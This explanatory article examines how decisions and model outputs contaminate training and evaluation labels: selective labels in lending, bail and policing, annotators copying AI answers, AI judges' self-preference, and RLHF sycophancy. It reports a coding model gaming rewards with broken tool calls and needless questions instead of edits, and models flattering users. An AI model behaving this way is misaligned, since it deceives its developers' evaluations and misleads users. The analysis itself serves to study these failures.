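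The practical rule is to list every step at which a program or a person chooses between versions, and to ask which outcomes the comparison uses and whether the candidates could have affected them. The answer can differ from step to step within the same project:

| Selection step | Outcomes in the comparison | Forecast it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a checkpoint on erased forecasts | Profits that no forecast influenced | 6 |
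| Refitting to recorded profits | Profits that earlier forecasts influenced, treated as fixed | Each refit moves towards 10.5 |
| Tuning settings on live accuracy | Profits that each setting's own forecasts influenced | 12.5 |
| A/B test with a separate group for each version | Profits that each version's own forecasts influenced | 12.5 |

An A/B test, which gives different users different versions of a system, rewards influence less if the effects spread evenly across both groups. If one version's optimistic forecasts calmed the whole market, the companies in the other version's forecasts would become just as predictable, so the comparison would not favour the version that calmed the market. Context swapping is designed to create this situation.

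Some companies now run such loops quickly. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, described in March 2026 how it retrains its Composer model on live user interactions and measures the result with A/B tests. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by about 3%, and slightly more of the model's edits stayed in users' code. According to a summary on daily.dev, Cursor releases a new checkpoint every five hours and found that the model avoided bad rewards by making broken tool calls and by asking unnecessary questions instead of editing. Fewer complaints can therefore mean better edits or fewer attempts at difficult edits, and a test that counts only complaints would count both as improvements.

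## What happens when decisions determine which outcomes are observed?

A company's accounts show its profit whether or not anyone forecast it correctly. But a bank that rejects a loan application never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid. The bank's records have *selective labels*, meaning that outcomes appear only for cases that received a certain decision. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear for a hearing only if the judge releases that defendant.

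As in the earlier hiring example, every recorded label can be true even though the model's answers determine which labels exist.

### A bank that never learns about the people it rejects

Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans at a bank that uses a model to predict each applicant's chance of default and approves everyone below 20%. The model predicts 5% for 600 applicants, who get their loans. It predicts 40% for the other 400, who are all self-employed, because its training data on self-employed borrowers came from a recession. The bank rejects them.

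The first prediction is right, and 30 of the 600 borrowers default. The second is wrong, because only 15% of the self-employed applicants would have defaulted. The bank has turned away 340 people who would have repaid.

The next year, the bank adds the new loans to its records and retrains the model. The new loans confirm the 5% prediction but include no self-employed borrowers, so the model still predicts 40% for them. Ten more years of lending would add thousands of true labels without changing the 40% prediction. If the bank deleted the recession records, the model would have to extrapolate from loans to other people, and nothing in the data would show whether the resulting prediction was wrong.

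Retraining would have corrected the opposite mistake. If the model had predicted a 5% default rate for the self-employed, the bank would have lent to them and seen 60 defaults instead of the expected 20. Retraining therefore tends to correct predictions that are too optimistic and preserve those that are too pessimistic.

The bank could test its prediction by approving 20 of the 400 at random, which works like the counterfactual oracle's erasures. On average, three of the 20 would default. The standard error of the estimated rate is √(0.15 × 0.85 / 20), or about 8 percentage points. That result would cast serious doubt on the 40% figure, since a true rate of 40% would produce three or fewer defaults less than 2% of the time, but it would not show that the true rate is below the bank's 20% cutoff.

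Scoring the model only on recorded loans also creates an incentive to reject people. A correct forecast p has an expected squared error of p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 for a 5% chance of default and 0.1275 for a 15% chance. The table compares the original model with one that has learned the correct rate for the self-employed.

| Predictions for the two groups | Loans made | Average error on recorded loans | Average error over all applicants |
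|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 40% | 600 | 0.0475 | 0.1045 |
| 5% and 15% | 1,000 | 0.0795 | 0.0795 |

The corrected model is more accurate, but its measured error is two-thirds higher because the bank now lends to people whose repayment is harder to predict. Ordinary retraining does not reward a model for rejecting these people, but if the bank kept whichever model had the lower measured error in live use, it would keep the one that wrongly rejects the self-employed.

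The content recommender that scores better after driving away unpredictable users has the same incentive. Krueger and colleagues note that a recommender might fail to exploit this incentive, because predicting which recommendations will drive users away may be too difficult. This difficulty doesn't arise for a lending model, because a high enough prediction of default always keeps the applicant out of the records.

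### Reasons that leave no record

The bank's records show who is self-employed, but judges and loan officers also act on information that nobody writes down. Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. A judge releases the 60 whose relatives come to court and promise to bring them back, and 10% of those 60 miss their hearing. Of the other 40, 30% would have missed theirs if released. A model trained on the released defendants learns a rate of 10%, but the rate would be 18% if all 100 were released. More cases from the same judge would make the model's estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 18%.

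Lakkaraju and colleagues developed a method called *contraction*, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. If a court assigns cases at random, its judges see similar defendants. Suppose the most lenient judge releases 90 out of 100, so the record shows 90 outcomes. To test a model at a release rate of 80%, a researcher removes the ten released defendants whom the model rates as riskiest. If 12 of the remaining 80 missed their hearing, the model's failure rate is 12 per 100 defendants. The researcher can compare this with a stricter judge who released 80 out of 100 and saw, say, 15 miss their hearing.

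Contraction avoids guessing what jailed defendants would have done, but it requires judges with comparable caseloads who differ in leniency, and enough cases from the most lenient judge. It cannot test a model at a higher release rate than that judge's, or show how well the model would have done with the ten defendants that judge jailed.

Chen, Li and Mao (2023) recount in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* that Kleinberg and colleagues used the near-random assignment of judges to compare an algorithm with human bail decisions in 2018. In one policy simulation, letting the algorithm choose whom to jail reduced crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. These large gains partly depend on estimates of what people jailed by the judges would have done if released, because the algorithm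 would release some of them.

Chen and colleagues call contraction a heuristic and work out what one can infer in general from differences in leniency. They treat the assignment of a decision-maker as an *instrumental variable*, meaning something that affects the decision but has no other connection to the outcome. Suppose a bank randomly assigns applicants with identical files to two loan officers. Of every 100 applicants, the strict officer approves 60, of whom three default, and the lenient officer approves 80, of whom six default. The lenient officer's 20 extra approvals lead to three extra defaults, a default rate of 15%.

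Under certain conditions, 15% is also the default rate for all 100 applicants. The main one is that the difference between the officers' approval rates is unrelated to any risk that the files don't show. Suppose this fails because interviews allow both officers to identify 60 safe applicants, who default 5% of the time. Both officers approve all 60, and the lenient officer also approves half of the remaining 40, who default 15% of the time. The default rate for all 100 is then 9%, rather than the estimated 15%.

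Chen and colleagues consider the conditions for an exact answer too strong and derive bounds for cases where those conditions fail. In this example, the lenient officer's records contain six defaults and 20 unknown outcomes, so the overall default rate must be between 6% and 26%.

### Letting some cases stand in for others

If the bank approves 20 of the 400 self-employed applicants at random, each applicant has a one-in-20 chance of selection, so each one approved represents 20 applicants. Three defaults among the approved 20 count as 60. Adding the 30 defaults among the other borrowers gives 90 in 1,000, the correct overall rate of 9%. This method is called *reweighting by selection probability*.

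Reweighting works only if every kind of applicant has some chance of selection, the bank knows or can estimate that chance, and no unrecorded reasons affect who is selected. If a loan officer picked the 20 most promising applicants after interviews, perhaps only one would default. The bank would then estimate 50 defaults in 1,000 instead of 90.

De-Arteaga and colleagues (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that it is rarely reasonable to assume that everyone has some chance of selection. If experts find certain people very easy to reject, those people never appear in the labelled data. De-Arteaga and colleagues' remedy, as Chen and colleagues describe it, is to fill in a bad outcome wherever experts consistently reject a case. This helps if the experts are right, but for the 400 self-employed applicants it would add 400 defaults to the records,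 340 of them false, and the model would learn to repeat the mistake.

Incomplete labels are sometimes enough to show that a model could be better. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study the trade-off between a model's accuracy for two groups of people and its fairness between them. This matters to regulators because the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, and accuracy measured only on observed outcomes may be overstated. If whether a person's outcome is observed depends only on recorded attributes, and everyone has some chance of having their outcome observed, reweighting recovers the trade-off exactly.

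Without those assumptions, Liu and colleagues can determine only a range of possible trade-offs between accuracy, measured by the share of wrong classifications, and fairness, measured by the difference in approval rates. But they can still test whether any possible set of missing labels would make an existing yes-or-no algorithm one of the best available. If none would, they construct an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing labels are.

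Accuracy can sometimes be judged even when some outcomes are missing. Suppose 100 applicants had the same file, 80 of them received loans, and 60 of those defaulted. Predicting repayment for that file would be wrong for at least 60 of the 100, however the other 20 would have behaved. Liu and colleagues are still developing applications to real data.

### Testing a model that advises people

In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls working with a microlending company that wanted to compare a model with its loan officers. When an officer had approved a loan that the model would have refused, the company could tell from the repayment record who was right, but it had no such record for loans that officers had refused and the model would have approved.

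D'Amour explains a method from Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) that uses a randomised trial in which some decision-makers receive the model's advice and others do not. People make every final decision. Suppose that, out of every 100 applicants, unadvised loan officers lend to 60, of whom 54 repay and six default. Advised officers lend to 62, of whom 58 repay and four default. Nobody knows how many of the rejected applicants would have repaid. But random assignment gives both groups of officers similar applicants, so lending to four more people who repay means wrongly rejecting four fewer. The trial therefore measures how the advice changes the number of defaults and wrongful rejections, although it cannot measure the total number of wrongful rejections.

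A trial gives a less exact measure of how well the model would do on its own, because it doesn't show the outcomes for applicants whom the officers rejected and the model would approve. If there are ten such applicants in every 100, and either kind of mistake adds one unit of loss, the model's loss on those cases could be anywhere from ten units higher than the officers' to ten units lower.

Combining both halves of the trial narrows the range. Suppose the model would approve 70 out of 100 applicants. Among those 70, cautious officers lend to 50 who repay and two who default, while more permissive officers lend to 48 who repay and nine who default. Using only the permissive officers' records leaves 13 outcomes unknown. Since nobody can both repay and default, a researcher can instead combine the 50 repayments from the cautious officers' records with the nine defaults from the permissive officers'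 records, which leaves 11 unknown. D'Amour notes that this improves on Lakkaraju and colleagues' comparison with only the most permissive decision-maker.

The method assumes that an applicant's outcome depends only on the decision to lend, not on how the bank made that decision or on decisions about other people. This assumption fails if the bank also uses the model's prediction to set the interest rate, because a higher rate makes default more likely.

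### Patrols that find crime where they go

Predictive policing software uses crime records to decide where to send patrols. Residents can report a crime anywhere, but officers discover crimes only where they patrol. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with one officer, two areas, and an urn in which red balls represent recorded crimes in one area and black balls represent those in the other. Each day, a ball is drawn at random and put back, and the officer patrols the area that its colour represents. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of that colour is added to the urn.

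If both areas have the same crime rate, each should receive half the patrols. But the split can settle at any value, and if the model starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run split is equally likely. If a visit discovers a crime 10% of the time in one area and 11% in the other, the second area's share of patrols approaches 100%, whereas a split in proportion to crime would give it only 52%.

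With such similar rates, this outcome would take extremely long to reach. If the two areas start with equal records and we ignore chance variation, the quieter area's share of patrols falls to 10% only after the other area's records have grown by a factor of about 30 billion. The loop works faster when crime rates differ more or the software discards old records.

Ensign and colleagues also simulated two areas of Oakland, using estimates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day. Each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing after every round. When only discovered crimes counted, the simulation converged on sending every patrol to the first area, although it had only 56.7% of the estimated incidents. Giving reported crimes equal weight made the result much less extreme, and the model's formula then implies that about 60% of patrols would go there. This improvement depends on residents' reports matching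 the true crime rates.

Their correction removes some discovered crimes from the training data. If officers go to area A 90% of the time and area B 10% of the time, the program discards 90% of the crimes discovered in A and 10% of those discovered in B. The crimes it keeps amount to 0.09 of the crime rate in both areas (0.9 × 0.1 in A and 0.1 × 0.9 in B), so the extra patrols no longer distort the comparison. Weighting each record by one over the probability of a patrol there would have the same effect, as in reweighting loans.

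Ensign and colleagues tested the correction on PredPol, a commercial policing program, in 300 simulated one-year runs. Without the correction, PredPol's predictions varied wildly between runs and did not settle on the right proportions. With it, they fluctuated around the right proportions but were still noisy.

The correction has an advantage over most reweighting because the program chooses the patrols, so their probabilities are known. But it assumes that the crimes officers discover match the true crime rate in each area. If officers search people more often in one area, they may discover a larger share of its crimes, and correcting for the number of patrols wouldn't remove that difference. Ensign and colleagues warn that crime reporting also varies by area and type of crime, so their solution might not work on real records.

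### Treatment that changes the label

A record can have a label for every case and still mislead a model, because decisions also change outcomes. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home. One model learned that a history of asthma lowered the risk of death.

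This was a true pattern in the data. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma directly to intensive care, and the treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk on the same case, adds that people with asthma probably pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner. The labels correctly recorded who survived with this care, but hospitals needed to know who would be in danger without it. A hospital that followed the model might have sent asthma patients home.

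Caruana and colleagues later trained a more transparent model on records of 14,199 patients, 1,542 of whom had died, and found the same pattern. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, perhaps for similar reasons. The selection corrections used for loans wouldn't help here, because no outcomes are missing.

Experts could remove the asthma effect from the transparent model or change it by hand. Another option was to label every asthma patient as having died, but this would confuse receiving intensive care with dying. Withholding care at random would reveal the untreated risk, but it would usually be unethical. The original project had rejected its most accurate models, neural networks, because nobody could tell what other dangerous patterns they had learned.

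In the pneumonia records, doctors' judgement changed the labels. A model's answers can also change labels if a hospital acts on its warnings. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) gives an example in which everyone with a predicted risk above one half receives a treatment that always works. The new records show no bad outcomes among these people, so a model retrained on these records predicts a low risk for them. The warnings stop, nobody receives the treatment, and the bad outcomes return.

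Boeken and colleagues want the model to keep predicting the risk patients would face without warnings. They show that records made while the warnings were in use are not enough to recover this risk without experiments or further assumptions. One solution is to also record, both before and after the hospital introduced the model, something that accounts for the warnings' whole effect, such as each patient's treatment.

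The correction first uses the new records to estimate the risk for each kind of patient under each treatment. It then averages those estimates over the treatments that similar patients received before the warnings began. The new records must therefore include some high-risk patients who went untreated. Boeken and colleagues' example has none, because every warning leads to treatment.

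## What happens when annotators use AI to write the labels?

Every entry in the bank's repayment records and the hospital's survival records was true, even though decisions had shaped the data. Labels that people write have a further weakness, because an annotator (someone paid to label data) may copy an AI's answer, and the dataset will still list the label as human.

Some annotators paste the question into an assistant such as ChatGPT and submit its reply. Others keep the label their annotation software suggests. Scoring a model against these labels partly compares it with itself or another model.

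### How copying changes a model's score

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time. Annotators copy its answer on 30% of the questions, chosen without regard to whether the answer is right, and label the rest correctly. The model matches every copied label and 80% of the others, so its measured accuracy is

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86.

The whole increase in the model's measured accuracy, from 80% to 86%, comes from copied mistakes. The model gets 20 of 100 questions wrong, and annotators copy six of those wrong answers into the labels, so they count as correct. If annotators used the model just as often but caught all its mistakes, its measured accuracy would stay at 80%.

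Copied mistakes also lower other models' scores. A model that was always right would score only 94% on these labels. If the questions have yes-or-no answers, another model that is also right 80% of the time, but makes unrelated mistakes, would score about 76%. It would need to be right 91% of the time to match the 86% scored by the model whose mistakes were copied.

Copying doesn't always change which model scores highest. Suppose developers test several models, each on labels from its own group of annotators, and every group copies at the same rate c. A model with true accuracy a then has a measured accuracy of c + (1 − c) × a, which is higher for more accurate models. With 30% copying, models that are right 80% and 75% of the time score 86% and 82.5%. The better model still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from 5 points to 3.5, and the developers need about one and a half times as many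 questions to detect it.

The ranking can change when annotators copy some answers more readily than others. Suppose answer style B sounds more convincing than style A but is less accurate:

| Answer style | True accuracy | Share copied | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% |
| B | 75% | 50% | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 87.5% |

Developers who choose by measured accuracy will keep style B. B would score higher if annotators copied more than 28% of its answers. This is outer-loop selection for influence on the labeller, and it happens even if nobody designed either style to persuade.

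Copying can affect training as well as selection. When a label repeats the model's mistake, the loss on that question is zero, so ordinary training does not correct the mistake. A training method that tries various answers and reinforces the best-scoring ones would make the model more likely to use whatever wording annotators tend to copy.

### Which model did the annotator copy?

Labels are not independent of the model being trained if annotators copy its answers. When annotators see the model's answer as a suggested label, that answer can directly influence the label they write. If they run the same model in another window, the two answers come from separate runs but depend on the same parameters, so any change to the parameters that alters the model's answer can also alter the label.

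When annotators copy answers from an earlier version of the model, the labels are still strictly independent of the new model, as they are when a model trains on profits that an earlier forecast influenced. But the new model learns its predecessor's mistakes and scores well when it repeats them. Annotators who paste questions into a developer's public assistant are probably usually copying from an earlier version, since the version in training is normally newer than the public one.

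When annotators copy labels from another company's model, the model in training gains nothing by being persuasive, but it still learns the other model's mistakes. This may not lower its measured accuracy, because models from different companies can agree with each other more than they agree with people. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3.1 label the same 200 quotations. They measured agreement by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a model finds most of the reference labels and adds few others. Llama's F1 was 0.44 against labels from unassisted people and 0.62 against GPT-4's labels, so on this task Llama would have scored higher if annotators had copied GPT-4's labels.

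Using another company's model matters more when the annotator's job is to rate answers. If the annotator asks that model how good an answer is, the rating depends on which qualities that model rates highly. The model in training can then score better by producing answers with those qualities.

### How often annotators use AI

The best-known early estimate of how often crowd workers use AI comes from Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. In June 2023, they paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, a dollar each to summarise the abstract of a medical paper. They trained a classifier to distinguish ChatGPT's summaries from summaries people wrote before ChatGPT existed. It marked 33–46% of the new summaries as AI-written, depending on the confidence threshold.

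Those percentages correspond to 15 and 21 of only 46 summaries, submitted by 44 workers. Together, the 95% confidence intervals run from 20% to 61%. The researchers chose summarising because it is laborious for people and easy for a language model, so the result is weak evidence about tasks where the worker only ticks a box. The classifier passed one check, marking as human all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything.

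In a follow-up the next month, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) gave the same kind of task to 168 workers on Prolific, a platform aimed at researchers. They estimated that about a third of the summaries were AI-written.

More recent estimates of AI use range from 1% to 84%. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in the summer of 2025. They suspected AI use if a participant admitted it or showed telltale copying and pasting. They flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 84% of 49 on Mechanical Turk, but could not confirm individual cases. About two in five of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together.

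The largest study to observe AI use directly, *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers to 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. All the workers used ChatGPT at least weekly. Although 68% had used it on a study at least once, it had contributed to only 1% of submissions, and this share showed no detectable increase over the period.

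This is much better evidence than a classifier's estimate, but it covers only one platform and one assistant. Most of the workers also used other AI services, whose histories the researchers did not collect, so the true figure could be higher. But weekly ChatGPT users may rely on AI more than the average Prolific worker, so it could also be lower. The submissions came from studies of all kinds, and the rate for labelling work alone may differ.

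If 1% of labels were copied from a model that is right 80% of the time, the model's measured accuracy would be 80.2%, a difference nobody would notice. If 84% were copied, it would be 96.8%. Developers therefore need to know how often their own annotators copy from the model. Even within Prolific, the average rate of AI use is a poor guide, because the 5% of workers who used ChatGPT on the most submissions accounted for 64% of all assisted submissions. A dataset from ten annotators might contain almost no AI answers, or many if one of the ten is a heavy user.

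AI companies have the same problem with their own contractors. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that firms working for OpenAI dismissed several people for using AI to do their work. One contractor said that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands, though this is an anecdote and gives no rate. The contractors' work includes rating and criticising ChatGPT's answers, which is the kind of label that the model could influence. If any of them used ChatGPT to do this, one version of the model was helping to grade another.

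### How suggested labels anchor annotators

Developers often show annotators a model's suggestion on purpose, expecting them to correct its mistakes. Schroeder and colleagues tested whether annotators do so, using 200 quotations from conversations in New York about Covid vaccines. Annotators decided which of 20 labels, such as "Not wanting to get the virus", applied to each quotation. Five people labelled each one, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

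One group worked without help. Other groups saw GPT-4's suggestions as a line of text, as a line of text that said they came from AI, or as labels already highlighted on the screen.

| Measure | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five annotators chose | 40% | 81–87%, depending on the format |
| GPT-4's labels that all five annotators chose | 8% | 28–38%, depending on the format |
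| GPT-4's average F1 against the annotators' labels | 0.47 | 0.79 (plain text format) |

The unassisted majority rejected 60% of GPT-4's labels. If the assisted groups accepted every label that the unassisted group did, they also accepted roughly 70–80% of the labels that group rejected. This is much higher than the comparable figure in the first calculation, the 30% copying rate. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent the effect.

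The suggestions also changed the apparent findings about vaccines. Without them, annotators found four quotations in which someone based their decision on data, but with them they found 19, which would have led a researcher to conclude that this was a common motive.

GPT-4 was the same model throughout, so the rise in its F1 from 0.47 to 0.79 cannot reflect better answers. Llama's score rose similarly, from 0.44 to 0.79, when annotators saw its suggestions. GPT-4's labels may still have been better than the crowd's in some cases. The task was subjective, unassisted annotators often disagreed with one another, and the experiment had no independent record of the right answers.

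Annotators who saw AI suggestions had no sense of being misled. They reported more confidence in their work than the other annotators and passed simple comprehension checks about as often. They weren't faster, but the software also asked them to rate the suggestions, which took extra time. Schroeder and colleagues caution that experts, or people who know the community being studied, might resist suggestions better than the crowd workers did.

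### When an AI is the official labeller

Many projects now use AI labels openly. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) used GPT-5.4-mini to classify research proposals after a trial on 150 papers, in which two authors checked samples of its output. The model's agreement with the authors, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), averaged between 0.81 and 0.93 depending on the part of the task. If the authors saw the model's label before forming their own view, anchoring may have raised these figures.

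AI labels sometimes look better than human ones. For *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a very large collection of web pages, six people sorted 1,150 documents into categories. Each of them agreed more with two strong language models than with the other people. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes a statistical test for deciding when replacing human annotators with a language model is justified. Comparisons like these are informative only if the human annotators worked without AI, because copying the AI's labels would also produce high agreement.

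Label independence holds if the AI labeller is a different model from the one in training and answers each question without seeing that model's answer. Often, though, the AI is a judge that reads answers and scores them. AI judges have known weaknesses that can be exploited, such as a preference for longer answers or for whichever answer comes first. They can also show *self-preference*, a tendency to favour their own answers over those of other models.

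Self-preference is hard to measure because a judge may score its own answers higher when they really are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) separates bias from quality by comparing the judge's scores with "gold" judgments, which stand in for the answers' real quality. For example, suppose a judge gives its own answers an average of 8 out of 10 and a rival's answers 7. The difference suggests a bias of 1 point. But if the gold judgments give the judge's answers 7.5, the bias is half a point, and the rest comes from better answers or harsh scoring of the rival. The method depends on accurate gold judgments that don't share the judge's tastes.

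Self-preference differs greatly between models. *UDA* (2025) compared the scores that judges gave their own answers with the scores that other judges gave those answers. On one benchmark, the differences ranged from −38% to +90%, so some models scored themselves lower than other judges did. Other judges can share a bias, so these figures show disagreement between models, not necessarily error. Models may favour their own answers partly because they recognise their own writing. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) summarises earlier experiments in which models that were better at recognising their own output also favoured it more.

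Self-preference harms label independence most when a model judges its own answers during training, as in majority voting, because each update can change both the answers and the standard for scoring them. If the judge is a fixed earlier version of the model, the standard doesn't change, but the new model can still score better by writing more like the earlier one.

### Detecting copied labels

Detectors of AI-written text are unreliable on short answers and cannot check labels chosen from a list. About half of the AI-assisted submissions in Sehgal and colleagues' data included such choices, ratings or other exact answers, but Prolific's optional detector screens only open-ended questions. An internal document about OpenAI's contractors, obtained by Cox, forbids reviewers to use AI detectors because "they are not reliable". Reviewers instead look for a general pattern of signs, including repetitive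 wording and very fast work.

Speed is a doubtful clue. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed researchers about written answers from crowd workers. Of the 100 with experience of collecting them, 44 had seen AI-written ones, and 28 of those 44 named unusually fast completion as a sign. But in Xu and Malkin's study, the participants suspected of using AI typically took about ten minutes, compared with six for the others, although the difference was not statistically significant. (Nine of the 155 people who answered Velutharambath and colleagues' survey said they had used AI to fill in parts of it.)

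Records of copying and pasting worked better for Xu and Malkin, at least when people had to write something. Pasting alone is weak evidence of AI use, since people also paste their own drafts. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted on a page with an open-ended question. Many of the answers looked AI-written, including one with the phrase "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do", but the 45% is at best a rough upper limit on AI use. It would also miss anyone who photographed the screen and typed the answer.

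*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) checks labels with no text by comparing annotators with one another. The person who commissioned the labels first has an AI answer the same questions. The method then groups the questions by the AI's answer and checks whether, within each group, two annotators' labels match more often when they are for the same question than when they are for different questions.

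Suppose the AI labels 100 complaints "late delivery", and two careful annotators both find that the same 20 are really about damage. They always agree when they label the same complaint, but their answers to two different complaints match only about 68% of the time, so each scores 1 − 0.68 = 0.32. An annotator who copies the AI says "late delivery" every time. That answer matches a careful annotator's 80% of the time, whether they are labeling the same complaint or different ones, so the copier scores zero.

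The score measures what an annotator adds to the AI's answer, so it cannot prove cheating. If the AI were right about all 100 complaints, careful annotators would score zero too. The method also needs an AI similar to the one the annotators used. Zhang and colleagues tested their assumptions on two sets of subjective labels with five language models. They concluded that the method can detect people who copy the AI on some questions and work honestly on others, but that detecting more elaborate cheating might require checking many answers against the truth.

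### Preventing copying

In a second experiment, Veselovsky and colleagues asked some of 720 Prolific workers not to use AI and made it harder for some to copy the abstract they were summarizing. Without either measure, about 28% of summaries appeared AI-written. Directly asking workers not to use AI and showing them the abstract as an image reduced this to 16%. But among the summaries that appeared human-written, those from workers who were asked directly kept fewer of the abstract's important keywords.

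Blocking copy and paste can make answers worse. In Xu and Malkin's survey on Mechanical Turk, it reduced suspected AI use to about 28%, but 29% of participants gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy. Blocking also removes the pasting records that help to identify AI use. Labels written without AI can still be worthless. Cox interviewed a contractor for several AI companies who chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst.

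Workers have little financial reason to follow rules against using AI. Sehgal and colleagues found 60 AI-assisted submissions that had a payment decision and came from tasks whose instructions clearly prohibited AI. The workers were paid for all 60.

*Blinding* means hiding information that could bias the labeller. Hiding the AI's suggested label until the annotator has chosen one prevents anchoring, but it doesn't stop the annotator from opening an assistant in another window. People who rate answers have to read them, so blinding can hide only which model wrote each one. This keeps raters from favoring a model by name, but a persuasive style can still sway them.

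AI judges may favour their own answers even when they aren't told who wrote them. Research that *UDA* summarises found that large models favoured their own answers when the authors were anonymous. Showing the real names reduced this bias in large models but increased it in smaller ones. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) also reports that authorship labels can bias judges in either direction. Removing the labels eliminates one source of bias, but a model that recognises its own style can still favour it.

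### Labelling some questions twice

The most direct way to check whether AI has influenced the labels is to have other people relabel a random sample of questions without it. Schroeder and colleagues included an unassisted group in their experiment, which is how they found that the AI suggestions had inflated GPT-4's score.

The second set of labels can also be used to estimate how often annotators copy the model's mistakes. If the model scores 86% on the original labels and 80% on the unassisted ones, its measured error is 14% instead of 20%, so annotators copied 30% of its mistakes. With 500 questions in the sample, the standard error of the 6-point difference is about 1 point if the unassisted labels are correct. People also make mistakes of their own, but the estimate still holds as long as both groups make them equally often when they aren't copying.

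The developers would need to compare answer styles A and B on unassisted labels, where A scores 80% and B scores 75%. Correcting both scores by the average copying rate would still leave B ahead, because the error comes from the difference between the two styles' copying rates.

A second label from someone who also uses AI is worse than none, because both annotators copy the AI and their agreement makes the label look reliable. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4's suggestions made unanimous agreement with its labels at least three times as common. Annotators who are supposed to work without AI therefore need some supervision. Rilla and colleagues suggest live video sessions in which participants answer aloud. These give the strongest assurance that no AI was used but take far more staff time than an online form. They may be practical for a random sample of a few hundred questions.

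## How do language models come to learn from the effects of earlier answers?

Relabelling a sample without AI works for customer complaints, because a complaint's category doesn't depend on what the model suggests. It can't work for ratings of the model's own answers, since people have to read an answer to rate it. A language model's answers affect later training most directly through these ratings. Less directly, companies train new models on records of how people used older ones, and on web pages written with their help.

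### Ratings of the model's own answers

After a language model has learned from a large body of text, developers usually train it further on people's preferences. A rater reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. A second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict these choices by giving each answer a number r. In the standard formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

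1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If raters choose A three times out of four, r_A should exceed r_B by about 1.1. The developers then train the language model to give answers with a high r. This procedure is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF).

A rating must depend on the answer to be useful, so training on ratings lacks label independence by design. Developers hope that only better answers will get higher ratings, but raters also respond to other qualities, such as agreement with the user. Research summarised in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answers people preferred in a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. People and reward models sometimes preferred a convincingly written answer that agreed with the user to a correct one.

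*Sycophancy* is the tendency to affirm a user's view even when it is wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are more common among the highest-reward answers than among all answers. Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake in three of ten attempts, and two of those three are among the four attempts with the highest reward. Agreement then makes up 30% of all attempts but 50% of the top four, so training towards those four makes it more common. RLHF may not be the only cause. One study found sycophancy in models that had only learned from text, though a later attempt to reproduce this with OpenAI's models failed.

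### When users supply the ratings

Paid raters follow written guidelines and mostly judge answers to other people's questions, whereas users judge answers to their own, often with a single tap. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict the heart reactions that users give to about one in every 1,000 replies from Meta's AI assistant. They added its score, with different weights, to existing rewards for helpfulness and safety, then tested three versions of the assistant on live users, with at least a million prompts each.

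| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts per million replies | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,000 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | about 1,100 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | about 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

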